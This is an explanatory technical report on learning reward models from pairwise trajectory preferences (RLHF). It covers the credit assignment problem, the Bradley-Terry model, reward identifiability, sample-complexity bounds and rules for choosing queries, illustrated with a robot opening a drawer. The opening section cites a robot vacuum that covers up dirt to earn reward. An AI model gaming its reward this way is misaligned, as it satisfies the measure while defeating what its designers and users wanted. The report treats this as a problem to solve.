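# Learning Reward Models from Pairwise Trajectory Preferences: The Credit Assignment Problem

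## The problem: one judgement, many actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer usually writes the reward function, which scores the agent's behaviour numerically, but a good one is hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera finds no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and a program uses many such answers to estimate a reward function that would explain them.

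The person judges a whole stretch of behaviour, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. A stretch may contain fifty actions, most of them unremarkable, and the person's judgement does not show which of them determined it. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace preference-based reinforcement learning to Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to deep neural networks. It later became a central part of training large language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two names still overlap, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader term because it also covers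 corrections, advice and comments in plain language.

### States, actions and returns

A robot arm has to open a drawer, and a cup always stands in the same place between the arm and the drawer. At each step the robot is in some state, here the positions of the arm and the drawer, and it takes an action, such as gripping the handle. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. People often compare segments instead of full trajectories, and the definitions below apply to both.

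Suppose the person judging the robot has certain rewards in mind, one number for each action in the state where the robot takes it:

| Step | Run A | Reward | Run B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Swings wide of the cup | 0 | Goes straight and knocks the cup over | −2 |
| Hold | Grips the handle | 1 | Grips the handle | 1 |
| Open | Jerks the drawer open | 1 | Slides the drawer open smoothly | 2 |
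| Return | | 2 | | 1 |

The return is the sum of the rewards along the run. Textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. But Wirth and colleagues found that methods for learning step rewards from trajectory preferences use the undiscounted sum, on the grounds that a person watching a robot should not have to account for discounting.

Run B opens the drawer better, but run A has the higher return, so a person with these rewards in mind will probably say that A is better. The learner receives only that preference label, a single bit, and none of the numbers in the table. Training could produce a reward model that correctly penalizes knocking over cups. It could equally produce one that ignores the cup and gives a smooth pull a reward of 0, because the returns would again be 2 and 1 and the label would fit just as well. A robot trained on this second set of rewards would jerk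 every drawer open and take no care to avoid the cup.

### The task and the Bradley-Terry model

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) defines the task for an agent with a finite number of states and actions. The input is a list of trajectory pairs, each with one label. The output is a reward for every state-action pair, so a robot with 100 states and 5 actions in each has 500 unknown rewards. The statistical model that infers these rewards from the labels is the credit assignment model.

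Two assumptions connect the input to the output. The first is that a person's satisfaction with a trajectory is the sum of its state-action rewards. Novoseller and colleagues express this with a visit-count vector, which lists how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair. The drawer example has five pairs (reach wide, reach straight, grip, jerk, slide). Run A has the counts (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the rewards are (0, −2, 1, 1, 2), so multiplying entry by entry and adding the products gives a return of 2. This return does not depend on the order of events. If a person's judgement depends on when the cup falls, and not only on whether it falls, the model can represent that judgement only if the state includes the time.

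The other assumption is that the chance of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two returns: even odds when they are equal, and never a smaller chance for a larger lead. The usual choice of function is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues put summed rewards where the original has one score per item:

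$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(B) - R(A)\right)}$$

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, the sums run over the steps of each trajectory, *R* is the return, and *A* ≻ *B* means that the person prefers A. If run A has a return of 2 and run B, with the toppled cup, has a return of 1, the probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, while a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

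The formula is based on the contested assumption that people's preferences depend on each segment's return. A rival model replaces the return with regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

### Why people compare

The most direct alternative would be for a person to reward every action as it happens. Christiano and colleagues rule this out because their agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and rewarding all of it would take too much human time. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

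A person could instead compare single actions, but would then have to do most of the credit assignment for the learner. To judge that reaching straight is worse than reaching wide, the person must foresee where each action leads. Wirth and colleagues argue that whole trajectories are the easiest to judge because the person can see the outcome. Comparing trajectories deliberately shifts the work of credit assignment from the person to the algorithm.

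Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. The best numbers come from outside robotics. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. Some workers compared items and others gave each item a number, which the researchers then turned into comparisons. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and less error-prone in six. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for comparing and 17% for scoring, and the median times were 98 and 181 seconds. The exception was rating advertising taglines, where the error rate was 44% for comparing and 42% for scoring. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" in that task means disagreement between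 workers. None of the seven tasks involved watching behaviour, so the results support comparing robot clips but don't settle whether it works better than scoring them.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) objects that a comparison yields a single bit, which doesn't show how much better one behaviour is or whether either is any good. If both runs knock the cup over, the person can only say which did it less badly. The paper also cites White and colleagues (2024), whose participants found ratings less effortful than preferences. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) says only that comparisons are "assumed" to be easier.

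Shah and colleagues partly answer the complaint that a comparison provides only a single bit. They proved that, as data accumulate, the error in estimated scores shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for numerical ratings, up to a constant factor, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. But their theorem concerns items with one score each, so it does not establish how many bits a learner needs to divide a score among the steps of a trajectory.

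Comparing can also become tiring. In a user study for assistive robots, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked participants to compare videos of a robot in every possible pairing, a total of 153 comparisons. They completed about 41 before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, on clips of one or two seconds. Comparisons seem to take little effort when the clips are short and the learner does not need every pair.

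Demonstration fails for a different reason. People can recognise many things they cannot perform. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. It is hard to see how anyone could have demonstrated the movement. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to.

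Where demonstration is possible, it takes more physical effort than answering preference queries. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered preference queries about a robot carrying a mug with an earlier group of 12 who corrected a robot by moving its arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the corrections. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for the corrections, but chance could explain that difference with groups this small. The study gives no good reason to think that comparing takes less mental effort.

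### Why the learner wants rewards for single steps

A learner can avoid credit assignment by giving each trajectory a single score. Wirth and colleagues describe several methods that do this, computing the score from summary features such as the share of time the robot spends in each region of its state space.

In the drawer example, the best behaviour is to swing wide of the cup, grip the handle and slide the drawer open, for a return of 3. Neither run did this. With only one score for each run, the learner would repeat run A. With rewards for single steps, it can combine the reach from A with the pull from B. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to combine steps in this way, using a reward at every step. Novoseller and colleagues, for instance, use their estimated rewards in value iteration, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards from later rewards.

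Step rewards also transfer better to new conditions because they define what is good without describing how the world responds to an action. If a drawer is heavier, the robot needs different movements, but the rewards stay the same.

Assigning a reward to each step requires a stronger assumption about the person. Their judgement must be a sum of contributions that each depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). If the person can see that the cup is full but the robot's state doesn't record this, their judgement is not a sum of state-action rewards, and the learner will spread the resulting error across the features it can represent.

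### Three routes from preferences to behaviour

Researchers have taken three routes from preference labels to a policy, and only one of them produces rewards along the way.

The policy route searches for a good policy directly. Wilson and colleagues (2012) kept a probability distribution over policy parameters. They drew two policies from it, ran both, asked which trajectory was better, and raised the probability of policies whose trajectories were close to the preferred one. This method needs a measure of distance between trajectories, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to define in many domains. Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked policies without such a measure, but they had to collect new preferences for every new pair of policies.

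According to Kaufmann and colleagues, learning a policy directly from preferences was rarely used for a long time, until language model fine-tuning revived it. Control researchers have also adopted it. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry form but scores a trajectory by the probability the policy gives its actions. *SP3O* (2026) updates a policy from estimated differences in return between segments, without a reward model.

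The action-preference approach learns which of two actions is better in a given state. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with policy iteration, the repeated evaluation and improvement of a policy. The algorithm samples states, tries every available action in each, and follows the current policy from there. Comparing the resulting trajectories gives preferences between their first actions. A classifier for each pair of actions learns to predict these preferences, and the new policy takes the action with the most votes from the classifiers. Since the trajectories start in the same state and differ in their first action, this design removes most of the credit assignment problem. But someone has to keep returning the robot to the handle so it can try each action, such as a jerk or a slide.

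The utility route infers a numerical function that explains the labels, then trains a policy to maximise it. Novoseller and colleagues chose this route because rewards are fairly easy to interpret, ordinary planning methods can use them, and it may extract more information from each answer than the other two routes. The function can also be used to evaluate a new trajectory without asking anyone. However, any error in the function passes into the policy. Wirth and colleagues note that the function need not match the rewards in the person's head, as long as both lead to the same best policy.

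The rest of this report covers the form of the utility route that gives each state-action pair its own reward. The learner has to assign rewards to the reach, the grip and the pull using only the person's judgement that run A was better. It cannot leave this credit assignment to the person or avoid it by careful resets.

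## How much a comparison can reveal

A preference label carries its full bit of information only if the judge never errs and the learner could not have guessed the answer. If the judge picks the worse trajectory a quarter of the time, the most a label can carry is

$$1 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge errs about 25% of the time when the two returns differ by 1.1. The drawer runs, with returns of 2 and 1, are slightly harder to tell apart, and a label comparing them carries at most 0.16 bits of information.

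A robot with only 10 states and 5 actions has 50 unknown rewards. If the learner must place each one on a 16-level scale and starts with no idea where any of them belongs, it needs 4 bits per reward, or 200 bits in total. At 0.19 bits per label, that takes at least 1,060 labels. Learners can manage with fewer if the rewards are related. A neural network tends to give similar rewards to similar states, which helps explain how 900 comparisons were enough for Christiano and colleagues to train a backflip.

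Each label also bears on only one combination of rewards. In the drawer example, subtracting run B's visit counts from run A's leaves (1, −1, 0, 1, −1), so the label depends only on this sum:

reward(wide) − reward(straight) + reward(jerk) − reward(slide)

Gripping cancels out because it happens in both runs. If a thousand people judged this pair, their labels would show that the sum is close to 1 but would not determine any of the four parts. The rewards that ignore the cup also give a sum of 1, so the label could not rule them out.

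A different pair of runs can distinguish the two sets of rewards. If the robot swings wide and slides the drawer open, that run differs from run A only in the pull. The smooth pull would win 73% of the time under the person's real rewards but 27% under the rewards that ignore the cup, so a few dozen labels would show which set is right. Credit assignment from comparisons works by ruling out rewards in this way, and it depends on having runs that combine the same steps in different ways.

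### What no number of labels can settle

The drawer task allows four runs, since there are two ways to reach and two ways to pull. Comparing all four runs, however many times, reveals only the difference in reward between the two reaches and the difference in reward between the two pulls. These two numbers are not enough to determine the task's five rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this situation in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit even infinite data equally well. Comparisons of summed rewards cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward function.

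If two segments have equal length, adding the same constant to every reward changes both returns by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

The other is potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and add to each reward the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Along a segment that starts in *s*₀ and ends in *s*ₙ, the additions cancel in sequence:

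$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Two segments with the same first and last states therefore gain the same amount, whatever happens in between. Suppose the potential is 1 in the state where the arm has reached the handle and 0 in every other state. The rewards for the two reaches change from 0 and −2 to 1 and −1, and the reward for the grip changes from 1 to 0. Runs A and B still have returns of 2 and 1, so no comparison between complete runs can show whether the point belongs to the grip or to the reach before it.

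This ambiguity in credit assignment often does no harm. Skalse and colleagues consider it harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the application. Shaping meets this condition when the application is finding the best policy. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, provided that the potential is zero in terminal states, where an episode ends.

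Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner can replace the true reward with the advantage function of any policy, even a bad one, and still find the best policy. The advantage equals the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current state, so it is the true reward shaped by that policy's values. The Q-function, which scores an action by the return expected after taking it and does not subtract the value of the state, has no such guarantee, and the paper shows that it can lead to a worse policy. So the step rewards have no unique correct values, and a learner can divide the credit in many ways that all produce the same behaviour.

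Adding a constant to every reward is riskier. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, all returns shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. But suppose a safety sensor stops the robot as soon as the cup falls. The best run (wide, grip, slide) takes three steps and returns 3, while knocking the cup over takes one step and returns −2. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these returns to −6 and −5, so the best policy is now to hit the cup at once. Comparisons between three-step runs would never reveal this error. Adding a positive constant instead encourages the robot to hover beside the handle until time runs out.

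Adding a constant to every reward does no harm in a task that never ends, because it is a form of shaping. With a discount factor γ, giving every state the same potential *k* changes every reward by the constant −(1 − γ)*k*. If episodes can end, the terminal state must have zero potential, so the final step's reward changes by −*k* instead. This equals the discounted total of the constants the agent would have collected by continuing forever. Adding the same constant at every step omits this final adjustment, so it rewards or punishes ending the episode.

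Shaping can also cause trouble in two situations. First, if the compared runs always end in the same state but the robot can finish in several, such as with the drawer open or jammed, the labels do not show which ending is better. Second, the learner may fit its rewards to undiscounted sums and then train a policy with a discount factor. The shaping terms then do not fully cancel, and a spurious bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(*s*′) remains on every move into a state *s*′. With γ at 0.99, the bonus is 1% of the potential, which matters only if the potentials are large or the robot can collect it many times.

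Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal a constant added to every reward, and comparing segments with different endings would reveal the potentials. The overall scale of the rewards can be learned if the judge errs as in the Bradley-Terry model, because the judge then chooses the segment with the higher return 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. If the judge always chose the higher return, doubling every reward would leave every label the same.

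### Regret when the learner chooses what to run

A learner that only has to act well can ignore any of these ambiguities that don't make its policy worse. The question is then how many labels it needs to find a good policy. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) answers this for a learner that chooses which policies to try as it learns. In each of *T* rounds, it picks two policies, runs each once and receives one label. Its regret in a round is the average amount by which the two policies fall short of the best one, and the total over all rounds measures how much performance it lost while learning.

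They describe each trajectory by *d* features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights by logistic regression on the labels so far and keeps a region of weights that remain plausible. If it knows how actions change the state, total regret grows in proportion to *d*√*T*, apart from logarithms and factors such as the horizon *H*, the number of steps in an episode. If it has to learn that as well, the bound is

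$$\tilde{O}\left(\left(\sqrt{d} + H^2 + |S|\right)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{|S||A|TH}\right)$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions and the tilde hides logarithms. Since total regret grows with √*T*, the average per round shrinks as 1/√*T*, and halving it takes four times as many labels. Novoseller and colleagues had earlier proved only that the regret of their dueling posterior sampling eventually grows more slowly than *T*.

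The features in Pacchiano and colleagues' analysis can be visit counts or other properties of a trajectory. A feature might record whether the cup fell before the drawer opened, which no sum of state-action rewards can express, so the guarantee covers judgements outside the additive model. The guarantee also shows that a learner can approach the best policy without assigning a reward to any single step, so low regret is not evidence of correct credit assignment.

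### Coverage

Many learners cannot experiment and have to use a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier policy produced. Jia and colleagues study this case, starting with labels that give the total reward of each trajectory. Their method uses least squares to fit step rewards whose sums approximate these totals, then passes the step rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

A fitted reward model can get the total reward of each trajectory right while getting the rewards of individual steps wrong. It might overrate one step and underrate another, so that the errors cancel on the trajectories in the data. A new policy combines steps differently, so the errors might add up on its trajectories.

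How bad this can get depends on coverage, which compares how often the new policy does something with how often the old one did. There are two ways to measure it:

$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

Trajectory coverage compares the probabilities of whole trajectories τ under the new and old policies, and state-action coverage, *C*ₛₐ, compares the probabilities of visiting a state-action pair at a given step. Lower values are better. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random for 50 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Each pair the new policy visits is twice as likely as under the old policy, so *C*ₛₐ is 2. But the old policy had a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of producing the new policy's trajectory, so trajectory coverage is about 10¹⁵.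 An analysis that depended on trajectory coverage would require an impossible amount of data.

Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. With *n* trajectories, the error in the return that the fitted rewards predict for a policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward has to be among the candidates.

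The proof rests on the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the error in the fitted reward for one step, and *f*(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory τ. The lemma bounds the average of *f*(τ)² under the new policy by about *H*³*C*ₛₐ times its average under the old one. So if the fitted reward totals are accurate on the old data, they are also fairly accurate on trajectories the old policy almost never produced.

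This is because errors that vary from run to run cannot reliably cancel in a Markov process. When the robot reaches a state halfway through the task that the old policy visits often, what happens next does not depend on how it got there, so the data contain many combinations of earlier and later halves. If the error on the earlier half varied between runs, the error on the later half could not compensate for it, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the error up to that state must be nearly the same on every run that passes through it, and the error after it must be nearly the opposite.

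In the drawer task, a policy that chooses its reach and its pull independently produces all four runs. The rewards that don't depend on the cup fit the single comparison between A and B, but they would not fit comparisons among the runs from this policy.

The proof then extends this to the new policy. States where the partial errors do vary must be rare under the old policy, because otherwise the totals would not fit. The new policy visits each of these states at most *C*ₛₐ times as often as the old policy does, so most of its trajectories avoid them all. On those trajectories the partial errors are fixed at every state, and the total stays small. The remaining errors are differences between numbers attached to successive states. They are therefore a form of shaping, which explains why they do so little damage.

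The simple method needs good data coverage for every policy that training might produce, because training can drift towards actions whose estimated rewards happen to be too high. A pessimistic method, which judges each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, needs good coverage only for the best policy.

The argument depends on different histories leading to the same state. In a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the state is the whole text so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that state-action coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory coverage, so the advantage disappears. Their result helps most in settings such as robotics, where a robot's hand can reach the same handle by many routes.

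### The price of one label per trajectory

Jia and colleagues left open how much of the dependence on the horizon is unavoidable. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, settle this for labels that give a noisy version of the return. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and *H*. Their algorithm alternates between finding a reward function and a value function that fit the data but give the current policy a low value, and making the actions that still have high estimated value more likely. With enough rounds, the policy it learns from *n* trajectories falls short of the best by at most order *H*²√(*C*ₛₐ/*n*). Order *H*⁴*C*ₛₐ/ε² trajectories are therefore enough to bring the shortfall down to ε.

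They also prove that no algorithm can improve on *H*⁴/ε² in the worst case. Their hard example is a chain of *H* steps with two actions at each, one better than the other by a small amount Δ. The label is either 0 or *H*, drawn at random so that its average equals the return. Changing one action moves the chance of the high label by only Δ/*H*, and detecting a change that small takes about (*H*/Δ)² labels. A policy that gets a fixed share of the steps wrong loses about *H*Δ in total. To keep that loss near ε, the learner has to detect a Δ of about ε/*H*, and substituting this into (*H*/Δ)² gives *H*⁴/ε².

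For comparison, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order *H*³/ε² for learners that see the reward of every step. Learning from one label per trajectory therefore takes *H* times as many trajectories. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so with the same amount of data it is √*H* times as large. With 50 steps, that means 50 times as many trajectories or an error about seven times as large. The true gap could be smaller if no step-reward method reaches the *H*³ bound.

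Noise contributes to the need for extra data in this example, but exploration and unknown dynamics do not, because there is only one state at each step and coverage is good. If each label were the exact return, the learner could solve a system of linear equations after little more than *H* suitable trajectories. Preferences resemble the noisy case because a Bradley-Terry judge's label is also a biased coin flip.

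These rates describe growth and are a poor guide to how much data a given project needs. The lower-bound proof applies to datasets of at least 64*H*² trajectories, which is 160,000 for 50 steps. At that size, the error proved to be unavoidable is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 50.

The two papers' bounds look inconsistent because they use different scales. Jia and colleagues assume that a trajectory's total return lies between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie allow it to reach *H*. Multiplying Jia and colleagues' error of *H*√*H* × √(*C*ₛₐ/*n*) by *H* gives *H*²√*H* × √(*C*ₛₐ/*n*), which is √*H* times Ren and Xie's error. If ε is a fraction of the largest possible return, Jia and colleagues therefore need order *H*³/ε² trajectories and Ren and Xie need *H*²/ε², for the same coverage. Part of the improvement comes from a sharper version of the change-of-measure lemma. The papers also differ in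 their assumptions about individual steps, since Jia and colleagues allow a single step to account for the whole return, whereas Ren and Xie cap each step at 1/*H* of the maximum.

### What the preference constants hide

Both papers extend their upper bounds to pairwise preferences by replacing least squares with logistic regression. The horizon and coverage terms remain, and Ren and Xie call the rate the same "up to preference-model constants". Those constants do not depend on the number of labels, but they can be very large.

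How much a comparison reveals depends on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The curve is steep where the two returns are nearly equal, so a small change in return noticeably changes how often a trajectory wins. It is almost flat when the returns are far apart. A lead of 10 wins 99.995% of comparisons, and a lead of 15 wins 99.99997%. To tell these leads apart, the learner needs to see comparisons that the lower-return trajectory wins, and even with a lead of 10 that happens only about once in 22,000 labels.

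Ren and Xie's error bound contains the factor √(1 + 1/α), with

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \frac{2e^{\gamma H}}{\gamma^2}$$

Here γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in return (no longer a discount factor). When γ is 1, the factor is about 210 for 10 steps and about 10¹¹ for 50. Jia and colleagues' bound has a similar factor, *V*e²ⱽ, where *V* is the largest possible return. They regard exponential growth with the range of returns as a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. A less sensitive judge does not remove the problem, because γ² is in the denominator. If γ shrinks as 1/*H*, the exponential part stays constant but Ren and Xie's factor still grows in proportion to *H*.

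These are worst-case figures. Ren and Xie's constant uses the flattest point the curve could reach anywhere in the range of returns, regardless of which pairs are in the data. A dataset of pairs with similar returns stays on the steep part of the curve and should do far better. Their lower bound also concerns noisy returns, so it doesn't prove that learning from preferences must require this much data. Still, "the same rate" is a misleading summary for long trajectories whose returns vary widely.

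### When every step has to succeed

All these bounds assume that the judge adds up step rewards, but in some tasks a single bad step can make the whole trajectory a failure. One invalid step invalidates a proof, and a person might count a drawer run as a failure if a cup topples, however smooth the pull.

Ren and Xie analyse the extreme case, in which a trajectory scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Again there are *H* steps with two actions each, but now, as in a combination lock, one wrong action at any step makes the whole trajectory fail. If the old policy chose actions at random, only one trajectory in 2ᴴ scores 1. Ren and Xie prove that a learner needs order 2ᴴ trajectories to come close to the best policy. Their bound is about 260,000 trajectories for 20 steps and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 50, although state-action coverage is still 2 in both cases. Comparisons based on success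 would not help, since almost every pair would consist of two failures.

The result depends heavily on which policy collected the data. If that policy chose the right action 90% of the time, a 50-step run would succeed about once in 194 attempts, and one success would reveal the whole sequence of correct actions. Needing exponentially many runs is a danger for learners that start from near-random behaviour on tasks where a single mistake means failure. Ren and Xie identify scoring rules between sums and all-or-nothing scores that remain learnable, roughly those for which different step rewards still produce noticeably different outcomes on the data.

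Detecting one faulty step can be hard even when successes are common. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a process in which only the final result is visible as a success or a failure. The learner has to decide whether step *t* was sound or faulty. Later steps blur the evidence, because sound and faulty work can lead to similar states further on. Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference that survives each later step, and Δ² the size of the difference right after step *t*. A test whose two error probabilities add up to at most *q* then needs at least

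$$n \ge \frac{(1-q)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, a number that grows exponentially with the distance from step *t* to the end. With η at 0.9 and Δ² at 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end. With η at 0.7 the limit is about 32. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps in the first case. Running the process many times from the same point brings limited relief as well, because the runs tend to succeed or fail together.

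If later steps don't blur the effects of earlier ones, as when a fallen cup stays on the floor, η is 1 and the exponential growth disappears. Emadi's bound applies to judges who see only the result, but a person who watches the entire run also sees the cup fall. The bound is therefore more relevant to a checker of final answers than to someone comparing robot videos.

A step whose effect fades before the end has little influence on the result. In Emadi's example with a limit of 110 steps, a fault at that distance changes the chance of success by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so missing it does little harm if only success matters. The bound matters much more if the steps themselves have to be sound, as when someone will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

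### Whether step labels still help

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms, since labels on whole trajectories are statistically almost as good. Their theorem is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it, because it compares the two kinds of label only up to powers of *H*, and for 50 steps even the single extra factor in Ren and Xie's result is large. The theorem also assumes good state-action coverage, a judge who adds up rewards, and a learner that finds the best-fitting reward function among candidates that include the true one. Emadi notes that his setting does not meet these conditions, because its coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon. Language models that write token by token also lose the coverage advantage, and Ren and Xie cite experiments in which step labels worked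 better for mathematical reasoning.

The theory suggests that one label per trajectory can work for long tasks. Where its assumptions hold, the number of noisy return labels needed grows polynomially with the horizon *H*, not exponentially. In the worst case, a learner with step rewards needs at least order *H*³/ε² trajectories, and someone has to label *H* steps in each, for a total of order *H*⁴/ε² labels. A learner with one noisy return per trajectory also needs order *H*⁴/ε² labels. Step labels therefore save robot time, but they save human effort only if judging a single step is easier than judging a whole run.

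## Choosing which segments to compare

A researcher can make credit assignment easier before fitting any model by choosing which segments the judge compares. Labels on the two complete drawer runs could not rule out the rewards that ignore the cup. If she shows only the reach from each run, the judge will prefer the wide reach 88% of the time. The rewards that ignore the cup predict 50%, so a few dozen labels are enough to reject them.

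### How long a segment should be

A clip of a single step leaves no credit to assign, but the judge may be unable to tell whether the step was good, for example if a cup is still wobbling when the clip ends. When Kharyal and colleagues asked people to rate clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, clips of 50 steps were too short to judge. They allowed up to 200 steps, but no more, because much longer clips tend to make rewards harder to learn. Other tasks need fewer steps. In one experiment, *STAIR* (2025) compared clips of 20 steps, about a second of video.

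Short clips also give weaker evidence. If one way of moving earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers it 52.5% of the time in a one-step clip and 99.3% of the time in a 50-step clip.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested segments of 1, 35 and 50 steps on a simulated running robot, with 300 labels from each of two simulated judges. The robot learned faster at first from the shorter segments, but progress with these levelled off after about 200,000 steps of experience, and the 50-step segments overtook them. Simulated judges compute returns directly and need no context, so the advantage can't come from giving them more of it. It probably comes from each label covering more behaviour. However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports synthetic tests with seven lengths from 1 to 20 steps, in which longer segments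 helped a great deal in one test and not at all in another.

Most experiments compare segments of equal length, so their labels can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) collected a second round of labels on pairs chosen to determine that constant.

### Rules for picking a pair

A thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs, but a person might label only a few hundred. The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random. The alternatives choose pairs using the labels collected so far, which still leave many reward functions plausible.

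Christiano and colleagues used selection by disagreement. They trained several reward models on the same labels, then requested new labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. A version that needs less compute uses one model and picks the pairs for which its prediction has the highest entropy, meaning it is closest to 50-50.

Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, picks the pair whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the set of plausible rewards. For two options, the score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first option wins, averaged over the plausible rewards. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that, because this score peaks at *p* = 50%, a trajectory paired with itself gets the maximum score even though the answer carries no information about the reward. The method has worked in practice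 only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other pair before it finds this one.

They proposed choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain instead:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(p_\omega)\right], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p*_ω is the chance that the judge picks the first option if ω is the true reward, and *p̄* is the average of these chances. The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, which comes from the judge's own indecision.

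Suppose that only two sets of rewards remain plausible in the drawer task, the person's real rewards and a set that ignores the cup, and that they are equally likely. The percentages below are each set's predicted chance that the person prefers the first run in a pair, and the spread is the standard deviation of the two predictions.

| Pair | Real rewards | Cup ignored | Average | Spread | Information gain |
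|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A against a repeat of run A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Run A against run B | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Wide and slide against run A | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.16 bits |
| Wide and slide against straight and jerk | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.41 bits |

The pair that repeats run A gives the learner no information, because both sets of rewards predict exactly 50-50 odds and neither answer would be evidence for one set over the other. Volume removal and entropy still rank this pair above the last pair, which is the most informative of the four.

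Choosing pairs by disagreement avoids the mistake, because the spread for the repeat is zero. When the predictions are close together, the information gain is roughly their variance divided by 1.4p̄(1 − p̄), so disagreement and information gain often choose similar pairs. They differ most when one side almost always wins, because the judge is then rarely in doubt and even a small spread is informative.

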